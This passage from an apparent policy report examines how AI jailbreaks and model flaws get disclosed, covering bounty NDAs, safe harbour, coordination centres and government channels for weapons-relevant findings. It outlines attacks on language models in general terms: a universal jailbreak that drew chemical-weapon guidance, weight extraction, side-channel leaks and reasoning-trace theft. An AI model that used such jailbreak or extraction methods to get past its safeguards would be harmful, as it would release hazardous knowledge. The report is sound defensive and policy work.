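Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these NDAs remain in force after the flaw is fixed. Software embargoes, by comparison, lasted a few months, and finders could still warn other affected parties privately during that time. In their view, the current terms protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. This is partly a guess about motives, though the Anthropic terms are one-sided. Anthropic may use, share or publish participants' data indefinitely, while participants need permission to publish a jailbreak that no longer works.

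Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets a 90-day deadline for flaws that the company's models discover in other people's software. Software flaws are not entirely comparable to AI flaws, because a software patch ends most of the danger, but the policy shows that Anthropic considers a time limit normal where a patch is possible.

The NDAs may also stop a finder from warning other developers. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks finders to report separately to every affected AI company and promises never to restrict such reports. The closed bounty forbids disclosure outside the programme without consent. A participant whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model would have to work out which rule applies, and a cautious one would probably not warn the competitor.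 Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same problem with reports to governments. The public summaries of the NDAs include no exception for officials, although the full contracts may contain one.

People outside the programmes haven't signed anything, but they may have nobody to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone who is rejected, or who refuses to sign, has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak. That is somewhat too strong for Anthropic, whose May 2026 security bounty rules exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem, but offers no payment and no instructions for encrypting the message, so a finder who did as asked would send a working jailbreak by ordinary email.

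An address is also of little use if nobody replies. By his own account, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025, at the email address that the company's bounty rules give for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. The account doesn't include the company's side or say whether the jailbreak later stopped working, so xAI may have read the report and acted on it. But he had no way to know, and a finder in that position can't tell whether to keep waiting, try another contact or warn someone else.

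Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits could explain such silence. If a developer records a risk and someone is later harmed, the record could help prove negligence. This is plausible as a general incentive, but outsiders could not distinguish its effects from those of an understaffed safety team.

Bad terms can also drive finders away. Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon report on Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found mostly critical reactions to the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, an online forum, including one from a person who was interested in the subject but reluctant to sign. Forum comments can't show how many capable testers stay away, but some of those who do may post their jailbreaks publicly or sell them. Anthropic has warned that a lack of well-paid reporting channels could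 push finders towards the black market.

### A narrower agreement

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs for harmful outputs and full prompts, but let finders describe their work at a high level once the developer has made a fix or a reasonable period has passed. They would also make exceptions for telling governments and other developers whose models have the same flaw.

This deals well with the lasting danger of the answers, because they stay secret indefinitely. The weak point is the phrase "high level". If a jailbreak combines a few simple tricks, a skilled reader might be able to rebuild it from a general description. The contract could avoid this by listing what a public summary may include, such as the model, the broad category of harm, the severity rating, and the dates of the report and the fix.

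The proposal gives developers an agreed period to fix a jailbreak, after which the finder could publish a summary even if the jailbreak still worked. Disclosure deadlines for software flaws put pressure on vendors in the same way. But even a vague summary of a weapons-related jailbreak alerts attackers that the safeguard has a flaw worth looking for. It would be safer to let the finder tell a government agency at the deadline and the public only after the fix. Most of the pressure on the developer would then depend on the agency acting on the report.

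Participants would still sign a contract, so the developer could still enforce its rules against them. The exceptions are harder to control because the people who receive the information haven't signed anything. After the Fable 5 episode, a developer could reasonably worry that a report to officials would take its model offline before its own staff had read it. Two conditions would reduce these problems: the contract could name the agencies and company contacts that a finder may tell, and it could require her to tell the developer at the same time. (In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third-party clearinghouse to notify everyone at once.)

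Anthropic's open cyber programme goes further than this proposal because it has no NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is much more open about cyber jailbreaks than CBRN ones because of pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown, rather than the severity of the risks. The pressure probably explains the timing, but the subjects also differ, because no patch makes a weapon recipe useless. That difference is a reason to keep the recipe secret, but not to stop a participant from warning another developer.

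A better NDA wouldn't help people outside the programme. For them, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want year-round reporting routes that cover both CBRN and cyber jailbreaks.

### Whether safe harbour covers weapons questions

Someone who tests a model without an invitation also risks breaking the developer's terms of service. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith testing. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not.

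In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, published a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. It extends an earlier statement for ordinary software, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. A company that adopts the new statement promises not to sue or report people for good-faith research on its systems, and exempts them from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make known that the research was in good faith. Good faith means testing designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public, and using the results mainly to improve safety.

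The statement doesn't mention weapons, but HackerOne's guidance lists "safety bypasses" among the things the safe harbour covers, so testing whether a chatbot refuses a weapons question seems to qualify. A private answer also harms nobody by itself, provided the finder reports it and keeps it secure. The case for protection gets weaker if she collects more answers than she needs to prove the flaw, stores them carelessly or shows them to friends. Stopping at the first success is therefore sensible both legally and for safety.

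Even a clear promise from the developer has limits. It can't bind a prosecutor or another company, and HackerOne states that third parties are not bound. It doesn't make possessing the information lawful in a country that restricts it. It also doesn't change the scope of a bounty, so a finder could have legal protection for a report that the programme won't accept. The exemption from terms of service might stop a company from closing the finder's account, but the text contains no explicit promise about accounts.

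Companies' own safe harbour terms can be weaker than HackerOne's. The safe harbour in Anthropic's security bounty applies when Anthropic, in its "sole determination", finds that the researcher acted in good faith and followed the policy. HackerOne advises against letting one side decide this alone. For weapons-related testing, HackerOne's most useful advice may be to ask the company first about anything the policy doesn't address. Written permission that names the subject would be far more reassuring than a general safe harbour clause.

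### Who reads all the reports

Wider access to reporting would mean more reports to review. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) raised this in a joint post in September 2025, published on AISI's site as *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies broadly welcomed bounties for bypassing safeguards, which they thought could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure. They also warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

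The agencies' advice is mostly about preparation. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they want developers to have mature security and disclosure processes before inviting reports, since otherwise the reports might not be handled properly. Developers should also define the scope clearly and deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before launch. The agencies drew partly on AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents. They left several questions open, including how public such programmes should be and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

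They recommend making reports easy to track and reproduce, with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing. Identifiers are useful for every report, but the advice on copying and sharing needs to change for hazardous findings, because a button that copies a weapons-related conversation makes a leak more likely.

The workload has grown since then, because people now use AI to find flaws and to write the reports. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company's main bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and reports are on average three times as long. A team that received 20 duplicates a week in 2023 and spent ten minutes on each would have spent a little over three hours a week on them. Fifteen times as many would take 50 hours a week, more than a full-time job, even if the longer reports took no longer to read.

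Google is responding by publishing more reports. It automatically discloses any report submitted from 1 December 2026 that earned $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix and seven days since the reward. Finders can remain anonymous and suggest edits before publication. Google hopes people and AI agents will learn from good examples. This policy is sensible for software bugs, but a bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks would have to remove most of the detail that makes the examples instructive.

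Anthropic's security bounty requires finders to check each flaw and supply a working demonstration, and Anthropic can close false or theoretical reports written by AI. A similar demonstration requirement for biology would reduce unfounded claims, but it would also push finders to produce and send the most dangerous evidence.

The vetted bounties avoid much of this trouble by admitting fewer people and giving everyone the same test questions. A developer can automatically rerun a submitted prompt on those questions and show the answers to an expert only if the prompt gets past the safeguards. An open channel could use the same check. The finder would submit a prompt or a session identifier without any answers, and the developer's software would reject prompts that don't work and group those that exploit the same weakness. Narrow jailbreaks would sometimes fail this check, so a person would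 still need to review a sample of the rejected reports.

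## Coordination centres for flaws that affect several developers

A bug bounty connects a finder with one developer. If her jailbreak also works on four other companies' models, she may not know it, and if she does, she has to find four more reporting channels. The developer she told first has little reason to warn the others, because a warning takes staff time, reveals a weakness in its own product and helps its rivals avoid embarrassment.

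Longpre and colleagues write that AI researchers asked them several times where to report flaws like this. The answer was often several places, each with different requirements.

### Finders who told everyone themselves

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a customer with ordinary access could recover a small part of the weights of several closed models. For two older OpenAI models, this cost less than $20. According to an accompanying web post of the same title (2024), they had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial models. They built a proof of concept in November, notified companies in December and published the paper in March 2024.

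The researchers notified every vulnerable service they knew of, plus several popular services that were not vulnerable, because a variant of the attack might have worked on them. They asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything from its models, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. Before publication, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper gives the sizes of three models that OpenAI had retired but, at the company's request, omits the size of its gpt-3.5-turbo models.

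This is about as well as a disclosure can go without a coordinator. Having employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI on the team probably helped, because they would have known whom to contact. Carlini and colleagues mention that another group found the same flaw around the same time, so staying silent would not have kept it secret for long.

Sending advance copies as a precaution to companies that may not have the flaw has little downside when the attack exposes part of a model, but it would be much riskier for a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, because every extra copy could leak.

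*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which exploits how a system operates, such as its timing. The researchers notified 28 providers of language models in June 2025, with help from Microsoft's security response centre. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral had deployed fixes. Other providers declined to, and several never answered repeated messages. The researchers delayed publication for the companies that were willing to act, and then published, which left customers of the remaining providers with a public flaw and no fix. That may be acceptable if it makes vendors take side channels seriously, but it would be a terrible outcome for a weapons-related jailbreak.

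A developer's response may also depend on who reports the flaw. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) concerns the theft of the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which developers often hide. A researcher named Green reported the underlying flaw in May 2026 and says the providers did not accept that it had any security implications. A second team later sent full technical details to all the affected providers, to Microsoft and to Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. The team had also found 182 passwords and other credentials in public datasets. Every model provider acknowledged this report, and the attacks then stopped working.

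One case isn't enough to tell whether the new evidence, the longer list of recipients or the second team's standing made the difference. But a coordinator could help with all three by asking Green for the missing evidence, finding the other affected companies, and sending the report under a name that security teams recognise.

### The Disclosure Coordination Center

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the March 2025 paper that proposed the standard flaw report, also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass those reports on. In Longpre and Appel's summary, a finder would send the Center one report, with tags that help recipients decide what to fix first. The Center would then work out who else needs to know, which may include training data suppliers, developers, model hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw last, after a delay. For sensitive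 flaws, the Center would set the length of the delay and handle developers' requests for more time.

Appel told Stanford HAI that flaws tend to transfer between systems with similar training data or similar architectures (the way a model's parts fit together). The Center could use these similarities to decide which systems to check first. For example, if a flaw appears in an open-weight model, the Center could start with the models built from it.

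Finding every product that uses an affected model would be harder, because companies often build models into their products without announcing it. The Center could let companies subscribe by privately registering the models they use and the types of impact they care about, such as discrimination or data theft. It would then match each report's tags against those lists. This would work well for a flaw such as bias in a hiring tool. For a jailbreak, an attacker could pose as an app maker and subscribe, so the Center would have to vet its subscribers and send most of them only a warning, without the method.

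Stanford HAI describes the Center as a kind of public clearinghouse, with a record of known flaws and what developers have done about them. Customers could use the record to avoid developers who leave flaws unfixed. The record would have to give much less detail about weapons-related flaws, since even a vague entry could draw attackers to an unrepaired safeguard.

In April 2025 the team was discussing a pilot of the Center with possible partners and planning a prototype website for submitting reports. The website now exists as FLARE-AI, but the Center still seems to be a proposal.

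### How far FLARE-AI goes

FLARE-AI accepts flaw reports and delivers them. The finder can choose from dozens of recipients, and FLARE-AI sends the report to each one through a direct connection if one exists, or otherwise to an official email address.

FLARE-AI leaves the rest of the Center's work, which involves judgement, to others. It doesn't set deadlines, follow up with companies that fail to reply, or decide whether a developer should get another month. It also relies on the finder to name the affected models. If she tested only one chatbot, the developers of other affected models will hear from her only if she suspects that the flaw transfers and adds them herself.

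Keeping no central store has a similar drawback. Two finders might report the same weakness in two different models in the same week, and FLARE-AI would have no record connecting the reports. The connection could be found if both reports went to the same database or coordinator, but each finder decides who receives her report.

CERT/CC can fill part of this gap for reports that finders send to its VINCE platform. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute that runs CERT/CC, told Carnegie Mellon University that a finder may spot a problem in one system but won't check whether every other vendor has it. CERT/CC's staff and the university's AI security team review the report and, if they think it is worth the effort, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that use their models. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes.

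Coordination centres work best for flaws that look like software vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier may not qualify for an identifier, given the CVE rules' advice on imperfect filters. CERT/CC could still choose to coordinate the case without one, but the finder could not be sure in advance that it would accept the report.

### What CERT/CC has learned from AI cases

Carnegie Mellon set up the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in August 2023 without building a separate intake system. Gregory Touhill, one of the team's leaders, said in Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* that people with concerns about an AI system could use CERT/CC's website, as part of its normal vulnerability process.

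At a security conference in 2024, McIlvenny and Touhill described the team's first six months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports their main conclusion, that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that mature security processes can evolve to handle them. They found vulnerabilities throughout AI systems, including outside the model. They also found that the systems' complexity makes triage and diagnosis harder, and that tools for identifying AI vulnerabilities are not yet good enough. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

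Their conclusion fits the cases they had in mind. One of their examples was faulty code on graphics chips, which can leak sensitive data from memory. An engineer can stop the leak by repairing the code. The team also concentrated on AI systems that matter to defence and national security organisations, and six months is a short time. The lessons are decent evidence that CERT/CC can coordinate repairs to AI software, but none concerns a report that is dangerous to read, so they provide little evidence about weapons-related jailbreaks.

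CERT/CC's procedures for involving many parties are more developed than its AI work. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) sets out a protocol for disclosure among several parties. But CERT/CC is short of time and already turns away some valid reports. The large number of reports that AI tools now produce is straining coordinators elsewhere too. Stanley (2026), who coordinates disclosure for large software projects with a maximum embargo of 90 days, describes their processes as "bursting at the seams" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. A coordinator that also tested each jailbreak on several developers' models would have even more work per report.

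### The Frontier Model Forum's closed exchange

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three types of information: flaws in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as groups trying to break into developers' systems; and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Unlike most bug bounties, the agreement covers both failed safeguards and the dangerous knowledge they were meant to block.

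The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains how the exchange works. The Forum built secure technical channels and a legal framework to protect members' intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law, which limits what competitors may discuss. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or preparing for incidents. Besides supporting safety, these limits also protect members commercially, because without them a company's rivals could use the jailbreaks it shared to show customers its product's weaknesses.

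According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. In May it reported that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member companies.

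Neither paper states how many jailbreaks members have shared, how quickly other members acted, or whether all six contribute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use this channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. As with the bounties, attackers would learn very little from such totals.

The Forum's closed membership suits hazardous findings because it limits them to a few recipients and gives each recipient legal obligations. But it also leaves out developers whose models may have the same flaws. SpaceXAI and Moonshot AI are not members. Moonshot AI is the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit demonstration. The Forum intends to pilot sharing with other developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

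A finder outside these companies cannot take part directly in the exchange described in the two papers. She can only report to a member and hope that it passes the report on. Bounty NDAs make this arrangement one-sided because they stop participants from warning other developers themselves. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could share a participant's finding with five competitors without her knowing, or share it with none of them.

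### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party clearinghouse whose four functions would include accepting reports year-round, from ordinary users and researchers, about models already in public use. It would also check submitters' identities and have them sign the narrower kind of NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend for bounties.

The coordination centre would then grade each report on a rubric that all the leading developers had helped write, and outside specialists would check any outputs that seemed to meet the threshold. A finder whose jailbreak worked on three models would get one severity rating instead of three.

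The third function is to coordinate the fix. The clearinghouse would notify every affected developer and the relevant parts of government at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. Simultaneous notice would have removed one source of confusion in the Fable 5 episode. The clearinghouse could also host shared datasets for training classifiers, so that a small developer could block a jailbreak without collecting its own examples.

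Finally, the clearinghouse would pay the finder from money the developers contribute and help her publish with credit after the embargo. It would also release statistics for each model on how often people jailbreak it, how severe the jailbreaks are, and how long repairs take.

The identity checks could exclude useful people. Someone who accidentally finds a jailbreak while doing homework may not want to hand over a passport and sign a contract. FLARE-AI, by contrast, lets people report anonymously. The clearinghouse could accept a first report from anyone, with the outputs left out, and require vetting only before paying the reporter or sharing confidential information.

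### How the designs differ

The table compares the three designs and adds FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC, since finders can already use CERT/CC.

| Design | Who may submit? | Who learns of a report? | Who can publish if a developer objects? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Any finder | Affected companies and agencies, then the public | The Center, after a delay that it sets | No named funder |
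| FLARE-AI with CERT/CC | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Recipients the finder picks, then any that CERT/CC adds | CERT/CC or the finder | Largely the US government, for CERT/CC |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Member companies | Other members | Nobody, under the agreement | The Forum, an industry body |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Finders who pass identity checks | Affected developers and government at once | The finder, in outline, after the embargo | Developers, at least for the rewards |

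A coordinator can put pressure on a slow developer because it has the right to publish. A member of the Forum that ignores a shared jailbreak risks disapproval from other members and perhaps from a regulator, but it faces no deadline. The other designs set a deadline, but it puts much less pressure on developers when the finding is hazardous, because they know that a responsible coordinator won't publish the details. The clearinghouse's statistics would partly make up for this. A developer that took 80 days to repair jailbreaks that its rivals repaired in 10 would look bad, and the statistics could be published without revealing how the jailbreaks worked.

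The designs are compatible. The Forum already has legal agreements between six large developers, and an independent intake body could distribute its reports under those agreements instead of negotiating new ones. It would still need separate arrangements with developers outside the Forum.

### Theft and leaks

A body that collects unpatched jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. Longpre and colleagues list this among the risks of their own work, and it is one reason FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally by default.

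Avoiding a central store doesn't remove the danger, because each recipient still keeps a copy, and a dozen inboxes may well be easier to break into than one well-guarded database. A better solution is for the coordinator to hold less information. It could keep an index of the affected models, the type of flaw, the severity and the dates, and delete its own copy of the method after the repair. The method itself would stay encrypted with the few people repairing the flaw. The index would still be worth stealing, but a thief would have to rediscover the jailbreaks.

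Sending the method to more recipients raises the chance of a leak, and the coordinator can limit this by first checking which models have the flaw. In the earlier example, each of 12 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking it. If tests show that only five of them have an affected model and the coordinator tells only those five, the chance of at least one leak falls from about 11% to about 5%.

For each developer, the choice comes down to whether

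*pB* > *qL*,

where *p* is the chance that its model has the flaw, *B* is the harm that its repair would prevent, *q* is the chance that it leaks the method, and *L* is the harm that a leak would do. Suppose that *q* is 1% and that *L* is ten times *B*. If the coordinator thinks there is a 5% chance that a small developer's model has the flaw, the expected benefit is 0.05*B* and the expected cost is 0.1*B*, so it should hold the method back. If a test shows that the model does have the flaw, the benefit rises to *B* and it should send the method at once. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely for a weapons-related jailbreak, but the comparison shows why a cheap test is valuable.

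Each successful test may produce another harmful answer. The coordinator could reduce this risk by cutting off the model's output after a few words, which are often enough to tell an answer from a refusal. The coordinator would also need the developers' permission, since the tests may otherwise breach their terms of service.

### Whether competitors would cooperate

AI vendors' responses to flaw reports have been mixed so far. In the Whisper Leak case, some of the 28 providers acted on the report, while others declined to act or ignored it. Piao and colleagues sorted AI vendors into three groups by their disclosure policies. Only 16%, mostly companies that build models, were proactive and stated which AI problems they accept reports about. In the other two groups, 44% did not mention AI in their policies, and 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them.

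A coordinator reduces how much companies need to cooperate, because it warns a company's rivals so that the company doesn't have to. Each company only has to read the reports it receives and repair its own model, which is in its own interest more often than warning competitors is. This arrangement also covers flaws that outsiders find.

Flaws that a developer's own staff discover are harder to share, because the coordinator learns of them only if the developer chooses to report them. Suppose that a company loses *c* by sharing a finding and each of the other five members of the Forum gains *b*. If all six share one finding each, every company gains 5*b* − *c*, so all six benefit if *b* is more than a fifth of *c*. But each company could avoid that loss by staying quiet and still learn from the rest. A closed group can address this by excluding members that never contribute, which is an advantage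 over an open mailing list. This works only if members can see who contributes, and outsiders cannot check.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less information if doing so triggers a duty to report to a regulator, and it wants information sharing kept separate from regulatory reporting. This separation is sensible for early warnings and near misses, but it would not justify keeping a regulator uninformed about a severe jailbreak that several developers had failed to repair.

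### Whether the funders would control it

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to fund the clearinghouse's rewards and help write its rubric. Developers would then be paying for unfavourable findings about themselves. If they also covered the clearinghouse's running costs, it might hesitate to give a large contributor a poor rating.

How the clearinghouse collects its money probably matters more than who provides it. If developers paid a fee for each severe jailbreak of their models, they would save money whenever a grader chose a lower rating, and a clearinghouse that kept part of each fee would gain from higher ratings. A fixed contribution, set several years ahead and scaled to each company's revenue, would avoid both problems. Outside specialists could do the grading under contracts that the developers can't cancel, and the published statistics would let people notice if one company's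 jailbreaks kept receiving suspiciously low ratings.

Public money is an alternative, and CERT/CC shows that it can last for decades. Its parent institute is a federally funded research centre sponsored by the US Defense Department, and the Department of Homeland Security paid for Householder's protocol. But governments have their own interests. AISIRT's focus on systems that defence organisations use is a mild example. The dispute over Fable 5 is a stronger one, because a developer in conflict with an administration would hesitate to send its worst findings to a body funded by that administration. Foreign developers might refuse altogether. A mixture of industry and government money, ideally from more than one country, would make it harder for any single funder to threaten the budget.

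## Restricted channels for weapons-relevant findings

The proposed coordination centres would mainly send reports to developers, who can repair their safeguards. Those repairs aren't enough if an attacker already has a correct answer, or can get one from a model that nobody will repair. Other organisations may still be able to stop the attack. Companies that make DNA to order can check their orders more carefully, health agencies can prepare tests and treatments, and power companies can patch their computers.

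AI developers and DNA synthesis companies can't act on a finding unless they hear about it. A restricted channel could be used to inform them without making the finding public, because it is open only to vetted recipients and limits what they may pass on. Each recipient can be sent a different report. A DNA synthesis company needs to know what kind of order to look for, but has no use for the prompt that got past the safeguard. The developer needs that prompt, but can often fix the problem without seeing the model's answer.

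### From finder to defender

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed plan for such a channel in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and adapted coordinated disclosure to dual-use capabilities. These are model abilities that seriously threaten security or public health, though many also have good uses. Examples include making it much easier for non-experts to obtain CBRN weapons, and finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.

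The definition comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also required some developers to report test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the mandatory part of the plan would now need a new legal basis.

A software vendor uses an embargo to write a patch, while in this plan the embargo gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can use the capability. O'Brien and colleagues write that the embargo works only if attackers don't know about the capability or have no access to a model that has it. If an open-weight model has the capability, defenders can rely only on attackers not noticing it.

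The finder may be an independent researcher or may work for the developer, an evaluator the developer hired, or a government testing team. O'Brien and colleagues expected most reports to come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models, and wanted Congress to require those companies to report. Under their proposal, everyone else could report voluntarily, and employees who thought their company was hiding something would have a protected way to report it to government staff who understand AI.

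The plan is least specific about what should trigger a report. Developers would report the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, but O'Brien and colleagues leave the threshold to a future standard, which NIST would develop with industry. They suggest modelling the standard on the system that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses to sort software flaws by the response they need, from "Track" to "Act". They also warn that labels such as "high" could hide large disagreements, because one reader might take "high" to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000.

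Many of the experts interviewed independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. A developer that isn't sure what counts might report everything to avoid being punished for silence, or report nothing for fear that the legal protections don't cover a doubtful case.

The proposed report identifies the model, lists the tests and their results, describes the developer's countermeasures, and states how sensitive the information is. It leaves out the model's architecture and training methods because a thief could use them to build a competing system. O'Brien and colleagues don't say whether it should also leave out dangerous answers, though they want the coordinator to collect only what it needs for triage. A "full accounting" of a biology test could include a lot of hazardous material, so the report would need to keep the results separate from the evidence.

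Next, the coordinator confirms which field the report concerns, such as biology or hacking, and sends it to the right agency. Reports from known companies and evaluators would carry an electronic signature that moves them to the front of the queue. This saves time, but an outsider with an urgent finding could wait behind a company's routine test results.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. If there were 1,000 reports and all 15 people did only triage for 230 days a year, each report would get about three and a half days of one person's time. That is plenty of time to sort reports but far too little to find out whether a biological method works, so the agencies would have to do that.

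### What the agencies and companies would do

Each type of threat would have a working group run by a lead agency. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively assign biological weapons to the Department of Health and Human Services, chemical weapons to the Department of Homeland Security, nuclear and radiological weapons to the National Nuclear Security Administration, and cyberattacks to CISA, which is part of Homeland Security. If a threat could kill hundreds of people or more, the President and the National Security Council would coordinate the response.

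For a hazardous finding, it would be safer for the coordinator to send the working group a summary and give the evidence only to the laboratory that checks it. Sending the report to the whole group at once would be convenient, but the suggested biology group has 11 offices and advisory bodies besides its lead agency, and several more agencies would join every group.

Two imaginary cases show how the plan should work. In the first, a developer tests a partly trained model and discovers that it can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The coordinator tells CISA, which confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws across several industries and get them patched. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks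 achieve very little.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing later followed much the same logic.

The second case concerns a tool for designing biological molecules. Academic researchers test a new version before its release and find that it has become much better at designing viruses, including ones that DNA companies' checks might miss. They tell the developer, which must report the finding to the coordinator. If it doesn't, the researchers can report it themselves. The report then goes to the health department and the Defense Department, and a military laboratory tests whether the finding is real.

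Afterwards, the agencies may ask the developer to limit the tool to people at research institutions who have a reasonable purpose for using it. DNA synthesis companies and researchers work on checks that don't depend only on an order's resemblance to known pathogens. Other agencies explore whether the same tool can help design vaccines.

The outcome of the biology case is much more worrying because human bodies can't be patched like software. O'Brien and colleagues assume that many more people could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Better checks and new vaccines could easily take longer, and checks protect only against orders placed with companies that use them. Early warning still helps, but each month of warning adds less safety in biology than in software.

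The military laboratory may be the most valuable part of the biology plan. With the right facilities and legal authority, it could sometimes determine how severe a finding is, which the scientists in the drug-discovery case could not responsibly do. It would also create some danger, so it should test only findings where the answer would change what defenders do.

The law can also discourage finders. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets might face criminal penalties for receiving or mishandling them, though the courts have not settled how those laws apply to AI. In some cases, confirming the finding could itself be a crime. A safe harbour from the developer can't remove either risk, so the coordinator's legal protections would have to come from Congress.

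### The choice of coordinator

O'Brien and colleagues compared four possible homes for the coordinator without choosing one. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter memo for Congress, recommended the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department. BIS was already receiving developers' reports under the Biden order, and it knew the industry and had experience with AI hardware.

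The memo described the threat as a future one, stating that the models of 2024 gave no immediate cause for concern. It recommended a small office that could grow if the evidence changed.

BIS looks like a worse choice after June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. A developer that volunteered a finding to BIS would be informing the bureau that could restrict its product. Kraprayoon and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and suggested contracts that limit how agencies may use what developers tell them. But a contract would offer little protection if officials thought the finding showed an emergency.

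The memo also considers other candidates for coordinator. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had AI expertise and was not a regulator, so companies might be more willing to talk to it. However, it also belongs to the Commerce Department. CISA already runs information-sharing programmes with companies, and its parent department has responsibilities for CBRN threats. The Energy Department has classified test facilities and links to nuclear experts, but its AI office was small. If Congress created no government coordinator, an independent body such as MITRE or the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC could take the role.

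CISA seems better suited to receive reports, mainly because it is used to handling flaws in other organizations' systems and doesn't control exports. The health department and the nuclear agency would still have to do most of the work on findings in their fields.

### What the June 2026 order created

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities rather than weapons-relevant findings. Section 2(d) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with volunteers from industry. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for vulnerabilities, confirms them, and helps distribute patches.

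The section refers only to software vulnerabilities, not to flaws in AI models. "AI" is in the name because AI tools now find so many of the bugs. A bug in the code that runs a model would presumably count as a software vulnerability, but a model's knowledge of biology would not.

It is less clear whether the order covers jailbreaks, because it doesn't define a vulnerability. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* quotes a broad definition from federal law, which covers any attribute of software that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control". A lawyer could argue that a jailbreak fits this definition if a chatbot's safeguard is a security control. But the order's references to scanning and patches fit ordinary bugs better, so a finder shouldn't rely on that reading.

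The government announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that, according to an official, it should keep people from duplicating work on the same flaws and bring government and industry engineers together to fix them. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Both details would be essential for a channel that carried hazardous findings.

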